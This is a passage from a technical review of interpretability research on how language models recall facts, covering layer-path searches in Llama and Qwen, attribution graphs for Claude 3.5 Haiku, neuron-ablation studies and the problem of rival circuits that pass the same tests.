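The researchers also built hybrids from the first steps of a primary path and the last steps of the alternative. For example, a primary path of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and an alternative of 2, 7, 12 would give the hybrid 0, 1, 7, 12. At least one hybrid worked for 35.4% of the prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen. For these facts, a later layer can apparently continue from different intermediate vectors, and one layer on the first path may have the same effect as several on the other. No hybrid worked for the other two thirds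 of the prompts, so the early steps of the two paths are not generally interchangeable.

### Is the final vector the recalled fact?

Suppose the output of layer 9 at "Merkel" is enough for the model to answer "German" when we lock it. Locking leaves the earlier layers intact, and later tokens can also get the name from those layers, so we can't conclude that this vector is the recalled fact.

The team tested the final vector of each path by changing the layers' input at the name. In the table, "own" means the path's own intermediate vectors, "Gates" means vectors from the other prompt, and "final" means the output of the path's last layer. The last two columns show how often the model failed to give the right answer on primary paths.

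| Test | Path layers | Skipped layers | Layers above the path | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | own | Gates | Gates | 99.50% | 99.40% |
| Downstream injection | Gates | Gates | final | 44.50% | 56.05% |
| Path plus continuation | final | Gates | final | 34.45% | 53.20% |
| Global broadcast | final | final | final | 37.00% | 62.65% |

The knockout suggests that the later tokens still use the name's vectors in layers above the end of the path. But it doesn't test necessity alone, because Gates's vectors supply "English" as well as removing "German". Replacing the final vector with an average might therefore do less damage.

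Downstream injection is more informative because it changes only the path layers. The search had already confirmed that the path works with its own vectors in those layers, Gates's vectors in the skipped layers, and the final vector in the layers above. The injection gives later tokens Gates's vectors in the path layers instead of Merkel's partly processed ones. This change alone made Llama fail in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.05%.

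Suppose, with invented numbers, that the heads at "is" add 2 to the score of "German" relative to "English" when they read Merkel in the path layers, subtract 2 when they read Gates in the skipped layers, and add 3 when they read the final vector above. The total is 3, and the model answers "German". If the path layers also contain Gates, they subtract 2 instead of adding 2, so the total is −1 and the model answers "English". The final vector adds 3 in both cases, but this is enough to produce "German" only if the model can also read Merkel in the path layers below it.

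Conflicting information about Gates doesn't fully explain the failures. The global broadcast gives every layer Merkel's final vector, which contains nothing about Gates, yet in Qwen it fails even more often than the injection. Perhaps the early layers can't properly use a vector that has already passed through later ones.

In a separate test with similar results, the researchers gave a path layer Gates's vectors but restored its normal output at the name. If the model still answered correctly, the layer only had to transform the name's vector, and later tokens didn't need to read Merkel at that layer. In 50.1% of primary paths in Llama and 63.8% in Qwen, later tokens had to read from at least one path layer. This was more common on longer paths, and the share was higher on alternative paths, at 80.6% in Llama and 82.4% in Qwen. Downstream injection also failed more often on alternative paths,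 in about 77% of cases in both models.

In about 15% of all paths, later tokens already had to read the name in layer 0. This surprised the researchers, who didn't expect the model to have computed the attribute that early. Later tokens may be picking up the name itself rather than the fact, as in Lv and colleagues' account of capitals in GPT-2 small.

These results matter for methods that represent a recalled fact by one vector, such as probes and the linear maps for relations. A probe can correctly find "German" in the output of one layer even if the model's answer also depends on information passed to later tokens at other layers. For about half of the facts, the vector at the end of the path could not fully replace the processing that led to it.

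A vector from a higher layer might do better, because the researchers chose the earliest one that passed the test. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, copied the vector at a country's name from one prompt into another in Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer model, and let the higher layers run normally. When they copied Japan's vector into a question about the capital of Russia at any layer up to 21, the model answered "Tokyo". From layer 22 on, it answered "Moscow", because the vectors at later tokens already contained information from Russia's name.

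At layer 21, therefore, a single vector outweighed all the information about Russia that later tokens had received in lower layers. That vector had passed through many more layers than the final vector of an average primary path, and the layers above could process it further instead of receiving a frozen copy. Gemma is also a different model, and these prompts contained five solved examples, so the two experiments don't contradict each other.

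### How much depends on the search

A path passes if the right answer is the most likely token, however small its lead. Suppose skipping one layer lowers the probability of "German" from 90% to 40% while "English" rises to 30%. The search treats this layer as dispensable. If skipping a second layer then lowers "German" to 34% and raises "English" to 35%, the search treats the second layer as necessary, although skipping it changed the probabilities much less. The search therefore can't rank layers by how much they contribute.

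The pass mark also doesn't distinguish knowledge from guesswork. The model might infer "German" from the sound of Merkel's name, as Saynova and colleagues suspect older models did for many CounterFact prompts. In that case, a path that detects only German-sounding names would pass.

Like any patching between two prompts, the search can also miss layers that supply what Merkel and Gates have in common, such as being people. To check how much the second prompt affected the results, Hochman and colleagues repeated the search without it. They instead carried each path layer's output unchanged across the gap to the next path layer.

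The average length changed by no more than 0.05 steps for primary paths and by less than half a step for alternative paths. Shared information from the second prompt therefore seems to have had little effect on how many layers a path needs. Primary paths also ended at almost the same depth, but this is weak evidence because the search had the same upper limit as before.

The average endpoint of the alternative paths rose from layer 13.93 to 17.73 in Llama and from 18.06 to 20.87 in Qwen. Llama's layers 27 to 30 each appeared in 9% to 15% of alternative paths, up from 1% to 3%. The researchers suggest that conflicting vectors force the model to compute the attribute earlier, and that without them the greedy search delays the computation. If so, the location of an alternative path depends partly on what fills its gaps and is not a fixed property of the model.

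The choice of test can also affect which layers look redundant in the model as a whole. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared two ways to find layers to delete. One replaces a layer's weights with a copy of another layer's, and the other swaps two layers. In Qwen3 8B, deleting the layers picked by the swap test did several times less damage than deleting those picked by the replacement test. In Llama 3.1 8B, the damage was about the same with either test.

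Hochman and colleagues regard their count of paths as a lower bound, since a greedy search with only two upper limits can miss many combinations. This is reasonable for the number of sets of layers that can produce the answer under intervention, but not for the number of routes the model uses in an ordinary run.

### Whether the model uses the deeper paths

The researchers say they don't know whether the model uses the deeper paths without intervention. These paths could be backups or "degenerate remnants of the training process". Primary paths have a milder version of the same problem. Locking shows that the model has enough information by a certain layer after ordinary processing, but an ordinary run doesn't skip any of the layers before that point. So even a primary path with gaps is evidence about which layers the model can do without, rather than a description of how it normally recalls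 the fact.

The deeper paths also put the model in unusual states. A layer in the middle of the model may receive an embedding that has skipped all the layers below it, while "is" reads Gates at one layer and Merkel at the next. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* how easily a mixture of two natural states becomes unnatural. Suppose a model's states normally lie within a distance of 1 from (0, 0), and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we combine the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is 1.41 from (0, 0). Such a state can be harmless, but it can also activate a dormant pathway, as in the toy network by Makelov and colleagues.

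In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tried to measure how often this happens. They added hidden pathways to four models and kept them inactive on every test prompt, so that they could tell when an intervention succeeded only because of a hidden pathway. On a task about pronouns, they used gradient descent to find directions for patching in the altered models. With the pathways that were easiest to detect, 81% to 100% of the successful patches along these directions got most of their effect from the hidden pathways.

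They then looked for similar cases in the unmodified models by forcing later neurons to stay within the range they normally have when the model gives the same answer. In GPT-2 small and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside that range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of optimised patch on a grammar task. The check often misses pathways in which each neuron stays within its range and only the combination is unusual.

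None of these tasks involved factual recall, so the percentages don't apply to layer paths. But the search for paths is also optimisation, because it tries one jump after another and keeps the longest that gives the right answer. Researchers could apply the same check by limiting the later neurons to the values they take in ordinary prompts with the answer "German" and testing whether an alternative path still works.

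Csordás and colleagues give another reason to doubt that the deepest paths, which run through layers 27 to 30, are part of normal recall. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a two-step question and replaced the vector at one token and layer at a time with an average. In the second half of the model, this had little effect on the answer. The average alternative path in Llama ends just before the halfway point, so this single example doesn't count against most of the alternative paths.

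### Why editing may work away from the located layer

Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing barely predicts which layer is best to edit. Hochman and colleagues suggest that this is because recall takes several steps. An edit at any necessary step can change the answer, even if the layer that carries out that step doesn't store the fact. For example, if layer 4 prepares Merkel's vector for a lookup in layer 8, editing layer 4 alone could change the answer.

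They didn't edit either model, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is right, edits to layers on a fact's path should work better than edits to layers the path skips. This would be easy to test for each fact with their paths, especially in Qwen, where most paths have gaps.

The explanation can't account for all successful edits unless paths are much longer in other models. ROME worked almost equally well at nearly every layer that Hase and colleagues tried in GPT-J. If primary paths in GPT-J also end early, many of those edits were made after the name's vectors already contained the answer. The knockout test suggests that such late edits could still override the original fact because later tokens continue to read the name in layers above the end of the path.

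## Two-step facts: substitute models and small groups of neurons

The facts in the earlier sections take one step, such as from an athlete to a sport. Completing "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" takes two steps if the model goes from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. The model could also have learned to reach the same answer directly from Dallas, since texts often mention Dallas and Austin together.

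In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for these routes in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and concluded that the model uses both at once. They built a substitute for part of the model, drew a graph of how the substitute arrives at "Austin", and tested the graph's predictions on Haiku itself.

### A substitute for the MLP layers

Superposition can make a model's own neurons hard to interpret. Transcoders avoid this by using a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time, to imitate an MLP layer. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda) used them to search for circuits. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) then introduced a version that covers all the layers together, which Lindsey and colleagues used as their substitute model.

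Ameisen and colleagues call the units features. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and is active only if a weighted sum of what it reads exceeds a threshold. It can then contribute to the imitated MLP output in its own layer and in every later one:

imitated output of MLP ℓ = sum of (activation × output vector for layer ℓ) over all features up to layer ℓ

Training brings this sum close to the real MLP's output and penalises active features. The largest substitute for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active at a token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active and an error of about 21.7%.

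The substitute is a poor model of the original's overall behavior. When it ran in place of the small model's MLPs, its most likely next token matched the original's for 50% of the prompts. Small errors in one layer change the input to the next, so they can add up. To leave out trivial cases, the researchers had kept only prompts that the model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement might be higher on ordinary text. It could be lower for Haiku, whose MLPs the substitute reconstructs less accurately.

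### Error terms and attribution graphs

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the substitute. They run the original model and calculate an error term for each MLP layer and token:

error = real MLP output − imitated MLP output

They add these errors back as constants and freeze the attention weights and normalization factors at their values from the original run. The corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt.

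This agreement is guaranteed, so it isn't evidence that the features are right. If no feature were active, the errors would equal the full MLP outputs and the match would still be perfect. The important measure is how much the features contribute compared with the errors.

With attention and normalization frozen, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, prompt tokens and errors. Each contribution from a feature is its activation times a fixed weight. Here is an invented example for a feature that makes the model output "Austin":

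| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "capital" feature | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| "Dallas" feature, directly | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Errors | | | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 2.8 |

If the threshold is 2.2, the feature is active. Removing "Texas" would leave an input of 1.3, and removing "capital" would leave 2.0, so either removal would switch the feature off. Removing the direct contribution from "Dallas" would leave 2.6, so the feature would stay on. "Dallas" still matters indirectly if it activates "Texas".

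An attribution graph shows all these contributions for one prompt, with features, tokens, errors and possible outputs as nodes. Even a short prompt's graph can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential parts of the graph, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. They then group related features by hand, for example all those that respond to Texas.

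In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together promote "Austin". Another path leads from "Dallas" to "Austin" without passing through "Texas".

### How much the graphs leave out

Ameisen and colleagues measure the role of the errors with two scores. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from errors, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt through features alone. If a chain has three steps and errors supply 10% of the input at each, completeness is 0.90. The replacement score is only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73, because it counts only influence that passes through features at all three steps.

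For one prompt, which the small model completes with "telephone", the scores were 0.80 and 0.61. The second score means that 39% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes, which have no inputs in the graph and no interpretation. On some prompts, nearly all of the computation is hidden in error nodes. For example, when the researchers gave Haiku a request for malware with garbled spelling, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes.

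A graph with few errors can still be wrong about the mechanism, because the features were trained to reproduce the MLP outputs and may do so by different steps than the MLPs use. To test this, the researchers ablated features in the small model and compared the effects on later features with the influences shown in the graph. Over 20 prompts, the Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

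The researchers also made the same small change in the original model and in the corrected substitute. One layer later, the effects had similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the mismatch grew considerably over the following layers, especially in the size of the effects. One likely reason is that the substitute corrects its errors by adding constants. If the real MLP adds 5 and the features account for 4, the substitute adds the missing 1 even after an intervention that would have reduced it to 0. The researchers themselves mainly suspect the frozen normalization.

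These results support single edges in a graph more strongly than they support long chains. This matters for two-step facts, where the claim is that one step leads to another.

The features can also merge steps that the model carries out separately. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a substitute with a separate transcoder for each layer has Copenhagen features that activate a Denmark feature, and then the Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other from layer to layer. In the substitute that covers all layers together, layer 1 features for Copenhagen write directly to the later layers, so this exchange doesn't appear. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the simpler graph is unfaithful if the original model does have the exchange. Such a graph is also not a reliable guide to how many layers a fact needs.

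Because attention is frozen, the graphs also don't explain why the model attends where it does. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II with "B", for 1945, the graph traces the "B" to features on the correct option. It doesn't show how the model identified that option as correct, because this happens in the attention patterns. The graphs also show only active features by default. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are inactive for familiar names, and a graph of a correct answer omits them even though their inactivity is part of the explanation.

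### Replacing Texas with California

Because of these gaps, Lindsey and colleagues treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervening in Haiku. They inhibited groups of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features that make Haiku output a capital, and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features left the "Texas" features almost unchanged. When they inhibited the features for outputting a capital, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

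Part of this agreement is automatic, because the researchers hold the MLP outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer, which forces the features before that layer to respond as the graph predicts. They therefore give most weight to the model's output.

In the most informative test, the researchers took California features from a prompt about the state containing Oakland. They inhibited "Texas" in the Dallas prompt and activated the California features instead, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Haiku can carry out the second step, from state to capital, separately from the first. If it only had a direct link from Dallas to Austin, there would be no reason to expect the California features to produce "Sacramento".

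The swap is weaker evidence of how much the second step normally contributes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct path adds 4 to the score of "Austin" and the path through Texas adds 1. Swapping in California at normal strength would add only 1 to "Sacramento", and the answer would stay "Austin". At five times that strength it would add 5, and the model would answer "Sacramento". Ameisen and colleagues often had to insert features at well above their usual activations, and they typically report the choice of layers with the largest effect. Features for places other than US states needed stronger insertion to change the answer to the Dallas prompt. The smallest strength that changes the answer would be better evidence of the two paths' relative contributions than the change itself.

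Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are the successes. The Dallas example therefore shows that two-step recall occurs in Haiku, but not how common it is. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs.

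### Michael Jordan in a graph

Ameisen and colleagues also drew a graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the 18-layer model completes with "basketball" at 65% confidence. One path starts from "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, while another starts from the name and promotes basketball. Suppressing the features at the start of either path had a large effect on the logit of "basketball" and a much smaller one on the other path's features. This fits Chughtai and colleagues' finding that Pythia adds up separate contributions from the subject and the relation.

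The graph shows the lookup itself less clearly. The group labelled "Michael Jordan" includes features that respond to "Michael", features for other celebrities, and some that also respond to unrelated things, including one that is more active on the word "synergy". A layer 1 feature already detects the full name. Google DeepMind found nothing this tidy among Pythia's neurons. But a feature can write to every later layer, so this one might stand in for a lookup that the original model spreads over several layers, as Pythia does.

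### Eighteen neurons in Qwen3-32B

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, published an essay arguing that researchers may not need substitute models because most neurons are interpretable as they are. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes Cammarata's preliminary estimate that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main job. A pole is presumably one of the two directions, positive or negative, in which a neuron can be active.

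A neuron may have functions besides its main one, as with the baseball neuron in Pythia. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Neel Nanda worries that understanding some of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture. For faithfulness, the risk of an incomplete picture matters more than the percentage.

One of the essay's examples is a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar, the lion who kills the father of the main character, Simba. The researchers used an attribution graph to pick 18 neurons related to the film. When they removed these neurons, Qwen3-32B answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 24%, compared with 91% when they removed 18 random neurons from the same layers.

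Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, accepts this as a genuine causal experiment but notes that it doesn't show whether four of the neurons would have been enough, or whether a different four could have done the same. The essay doesn't report how Goodfire chose the number 18 or exactly how it removed the neurons. It is also unclear how much we can infer from the answer "Simba". When smaller models get a two-step question wrong, they often give the intermediate answer, so almost any damage to the second step might produce the same result.

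Some earlier evidence suggested that small groups of neurons can carry an intermediate step. Yavuz cites *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which found such groups in a task that leads from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Steering these groups changed the model's output.

Yavuz's own study is a small, single-author preprint. It selects groups of 12 neurons in four models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. A group of 12 has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test every one. The study doesn't test Goodfire's neurons, because the 32B model was too large for the available hardware.

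### Neurons that don't distinguish one capital from another

In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capitals by choosing between two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the margin, the logit difference between the right and wrong letters, and selected 12 neurons, in two layers, whose removal should lower it most. All the interventions in the preprint affect only the last token of the prompt.

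Setting the 12 neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The group also did well on other common checks. The effect of a subset was almost exactly the sum of its neurons' separate effects. Subsets with larger effects on one phrasing also had larger effects on others. On ten new questions, zeroing the same 12 neurons lowered the margin by 24%.

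Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions. The margin barely changed, even when the correct answer to the other question was the other letter. A neuron that carried information about Paris should have a different value when the question is about another capital, but these neurons had nearly the same value every time. Their typical activation was 2.53, and it typically differed by only 0.12 from their average on the other questions. Zero ablation therefore changes a neuron by about 2.5, roughly 20 times as much as swapping in a value from another question.

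The model evidently depends on this constant signal, but the signal doesn't indicate which capital is right. It also can't simply favour one of the letters, because that would hurt the model on questions where that letter is wrong. The strongest neuron was the same for all ten questions, even when Yavuz swapped the order of the options. Perhaps the signal helps later components identify the task or adjusts how strongly they respond.

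Such neurons could still belong in a complete circuit for answering these questions, just as a relation head that sends the same signal for every athlete belongs in a circuit for sports, but they would be a poor place to look for the fact that Paris is the capital of France. The result is less surprising given the answer format, because the model only has to output a letter at the last token. It may have identified the right capital earlier in the prompt, where Yavuz didn't intervene.

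### From Scar to Simba

The second study used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" and "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located?" Yavuz calls the intermediate answer, Simba or France, the bridge. The three models recalled nearly all the separate facts but answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 two-step questions correctly. The study kept 10 or 11 questions per model, all answered correctly with a margin of at least 1 between the answer and the bridge.

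For each chain, Yavuz ran the model on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and copied the activations of 12 selected neurons into the model's run on the two-step question. A chain counts as flipped if the bridge then has a higher logit than the right answer.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by the 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
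| Generated answer begins with the bridge | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest subset that flips a chain, median (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Flipped chains with disjoint subsets that each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The patch raised the bridge's logit by a median of 4.1 and lowered the answer's by 3.7, so it did more than suppress the right answer. Some flips were partial. For example, when prompted for the country of the city where the Beatles formed, Qwen3-1.7B output "Liverpool, England", which counts as a flip because it starts with the bridge, even though it includes the right answer.

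These results are weaker evidence of a two-step mechanism than the swap from Texas to California. "Simba" is the final answer to the first-step question, so the copied neurons may contain little more than an instruction to output "Simba", with no further step for the model to perform. Testing the second step would require inserting a different bridge and checking whether the model gives the matching answer. If inserting Egypt into the question about the Eiffel Tower produced "Cairo", the neurons would be supplying a country that the model then uses to find a capital.

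### Several sufficient subsets

The full group of 12 was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* chain, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. In 17 of the 28 flipped chains, at least two non-overlapping subsets could each flip the answer.

A single signal spread over all 12 neurons would give the same result, so this does not establish that there are two mechanisms, one of them a backup. Suppose, with invented numbers, that patching any one neuron lowers the margin by 0.6 and that the effects add up. If the margin is 3, patching any six neurons lowers it by 3.6 and flips the answer, and so does patching the other six. If the margin is 5, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine out of 12 must overlap. The neurons have the same role in both cases, and only the model's confidence differs.

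The real effects were close to additive, though the effect of a subset was usually somewhat smaller than the sum of the effects of its parts. The pattern also fits the example. Disjoint subsets existed in 13 of the 15 flipped chains with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a higher margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at the results for Qwen, so this comparison needs testing on other chains. High-margin chains may also differ in other ways.

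Yavuz looked for disjoint subsets only among the 12 neurons selected, mostly for their individual effects. Where all the sufficient subsets overlap, neurons outside these 12 might still flip the answer. Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets by their margins and didn't check what the model generates with them. In Qwen's *Lion King* chain, the four small subsets that Yavuz did check this way all produced "Simba", but they had two neurons in common.

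### Random neurons and matched content

Both studies use random neurons as a control, and the selected groups pass easily. This is expected, because Yavuz searched for neurons with a large effect on the answer, and most neurons have very little. The control shows that changing 12 random neurons doesn't have as large an effect, but it can't distinguish a neuron that carries "Paris" from one that is always on.

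A content-matched control keeps the neurons the same and changes where their values come from. This is resample ablation with values from a comparable question. Here the two studies differ. (A fall of more than 100% means that the model now prefers the bridge.)

| Fall in the margin | Capitals | Two-step chains |
|---|---|---|
| Main intervention | 27% (zeros) | 152% to 189% (values from the first step) |
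| Same neurons, values from another question | about 0% | 85% to 92% |
| Same neurons, main intervention on other questions | 24% | 9% to 18% |

The ranges show the medians for the three models. In the capitals study, it makes no difference which question the values come from, and the group works equally well on new questions. In the two-step study, values from another chain do a lot of damage, and the group has little effect on other chains. A separate group, which Yavuz selected in Qwen3-1.7B by zero ablation as in the capitals study, gave similar results, with zeros lowering the margin by 131% and values from another chain by 137%.

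The neurons in the two-step study therefore carry information that varies between questions, but that information isn't necessarily the bridge. Values from an unrelated chain contain no information about Simba, yet they had about half the effect of values from the first-step question. Yavuz concludes that part of the patch's effect is general disruption and doesn't claim that the neurons encode only the bridge. The estimates are also rough, because with 11 chains the 95% interval for the damage from unrelated values in Qwen runs from 2% to 140%.

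The first study also had the stricter control. All its questions ask for a capital, so swapping values changes the country and little else. The chains in the other study ask for capitals, languages, oceans and killers, so neurons that encode only the kind of answer required would also be sensitive to values from another chain. Two of Qwen's chains would allow a closer match, because they ask for the capitals of the countries with the Eiffel Tower and the Pyramids of Giza. If swapping values between these two chains left "Paris" and "Cairo" unaffected, the neurons would probably encode the kind of answer required and not the country.

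## Rival sub-networks: when different extractions pass the same tests

Several of the extractions described so far have rivals, such as the alternative layer paths in Llama and Qwen and the separate groups of neurons that could each change the model's answer to a two-step question. When rivals pass the same tests, the results don't show which of them the model uses, or whether it uses both.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would narrow it down to a single value. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to interpretability. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of criteria for validity. Two explanations are incompatible if they describe different steps, or if they place the same steps in different parts of the network.

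### Two components that copy the input

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) contains a very small example. The input X is 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1:

A = X, B = X, output = A OR B

There are four possible circuits: A alone, B alone, both, or neither. To test a circuit, we set every component outside it to 0. A alone gives X OR 0, which equals X, so it matches the full network on every input. B alone and the pair also match on every input. The empty circuit always outputs 0, so it is wrong half of the time if X is 1 half of the time.

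Researchers often settle such ties by choosing the smallest circuit. Here, that rule eliminates the pair, the only circuit that includes everything the network uses, and leaves A tied with B. Exchanging A and B wouldn't change the network, so no rule that treats components alike can choose between them.

The tie disappears if we change single components and ask each circuit to predict the result. Setting A to 1 makes the full network output 1, whatever X is. The circuit with only B doesn't contain A, so the change has no effect on it. It still outputs X, which is wrong whenever X is 0. These are the error rates when X is 1 half of the time:

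| Change | Full network's output | A alone | B alone | A and B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A set to 0 | X | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| B set to 0 | X | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B set to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |

The rows that set a component to 0 resemble Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which removes the same components from the circuit and the full model. The rows that set a component to 1 go further by testing what happens when it is active at the wrong time.

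Adding a test can only shorten the list of circuits that pass every test. In this example we know which tests to add, but finding changes that separate the rivals in a language model is an open problem, because the model has thousands of components and some backups may work only in certain contexts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers who can't separate the rivals report the whole list instead of one arbitrary member.

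### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that they could check every candidate circuit. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They defined a circuit's error as the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the network. Many different circuits had zero error.

A single circuit could also have several valid interpretations. To interpret a neuron, the researchers divided its activations into a range that means 0 and a range that means 1. An interpretation was valid if logic gates working on these values reproduced every step of the network. Here is an example with invented weights, in which the output is 1 if h₁ or h₂ exceeds 1.5:

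| x | y | h₁ = 2x − y | h₂ = 2y − x | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If we count a neuron as "on" above 1.5, h₁ means "x but not y" and h₂ means "y but not x", so the last step is an OR. If we count it as "on" above 0.5, h₁ means x and h₂ means y, so the last step has to compute the whole XOR. Both accounts correctly describe both neurons and the output for all four inputs.

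An intervention distinguishes these two accounts. If we run the network on x = 1 and y = 0 but replace h₁ with 1, its value when both inputs are 1, neither neuron exceeds 1.5, so the output is 0. The first account predicts this output, while the second predicts 1, because under that account h₁ still indicates that x is 1.

Such interventions didn't always single out one explanation in the real networks. In a second approach, Méloux and colleagues started with two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that responded to swapped values as each algorithm predicted. They found several groups that matched each algorithm perfectly.

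XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A language model receives far more varied inputs, but it also contains far more candidate circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that the number of valid explanations in these experiments grew dramatically with network size.

If the goal is only to predict or control a network, any explanation that does so reliably is enough, a position that Méloux and colleagues consider reasonable. But claiming to have found the algorithm that the network runs requires evidence that rules out the other explanations.

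### The same analysis on a random network

Some tests are so permissive that a network that has learned nothing can pass them. In a 2009 study, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The equivalent check in interpretability is to randomise a network's weights, repeat the whole analysis and see whether it still produces an explanation.

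*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares linear probes on BERT, an older language model, with probes on randomised copies of it. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but they didn't do significantly better than probes on the randomised copies at any layer.

In another check, the researchers trained probes on Pythia-160M to predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name. The probes' R², the share of the variation they predict, was already about 0.45 for the token embeddings, before any layer had processed them, and about 0.38 after layers with random weights. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so towards the end of the model, but much of the information the probes used was already in the embeddings. If we compared the probes only with guessing, we would credit the layers with all of that information.

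### A search that avoids the first circuit

Chen and colleagues looked for rival circuits in GPT-2 small. Their main task was indirect object identification. Each prompt mentions one person twice and another once, and the model should prefer the person mentioned once. For example, if Mary and John have both been mentioned and the prompt ends with "John gave a drink to", the model should prefer "Mary". The answer is in the prompt, so the task doesn't test factual recall. Their other tasks test grammatical agreement and code documentation, and the appendices don't add a factual recall task.

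They began with DiscoGP, in which σ(l) is the probability of keeping an edge. When the first search had found a circuit R, they ran another with an additional penalty:

overlap penalty = (1 / number of edges in the model) × sum of σ(l) over the edges in R

The second search penalizes keeping an edge from the first circuit more than keeping any other edge, so it reuses an edge only if that edge helps enough with the other goals.

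| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges, out of 32,491 | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy alone, with everything else set to zero | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Accuracy is the share of sentences for which the right name gets a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The two circuits contain 2,351 distinct edges in total and share 96 of them, an overlap of 4.1%. That is roughly twice the overlap expected from two random sets of the same sizes, which would share about 46 edges, though Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance.

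Rivals also appeared without the penalty. Two searches with different random seeds found circuits that both scored 100% and overlapped by 18.5%. The circuits from 20 such searches used 6,560 edges in total, but only 20 of those edges were in every circuit. With the penalty, the numbers were 7,382 and 11. The pattern was similar in Pythia-160M, but its circuits averaged only about 80% accuracy on this task, so they are weaker examples of rivals that work.

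Circuits A and B look more alike if we compare their components instead of their edges. Each contains about 70% of the model's components, and of the components that appear in at least one circuit, 64.2% appear in both. For two random sets of the same size, that figure would be about 54%. The circuits therefore differ mainly in how they connect the components. This makes it harder to say whether they are different mechanisms, since the same information can often travel from one component to another either directly or through components in between.

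### Three readings of the two circuits

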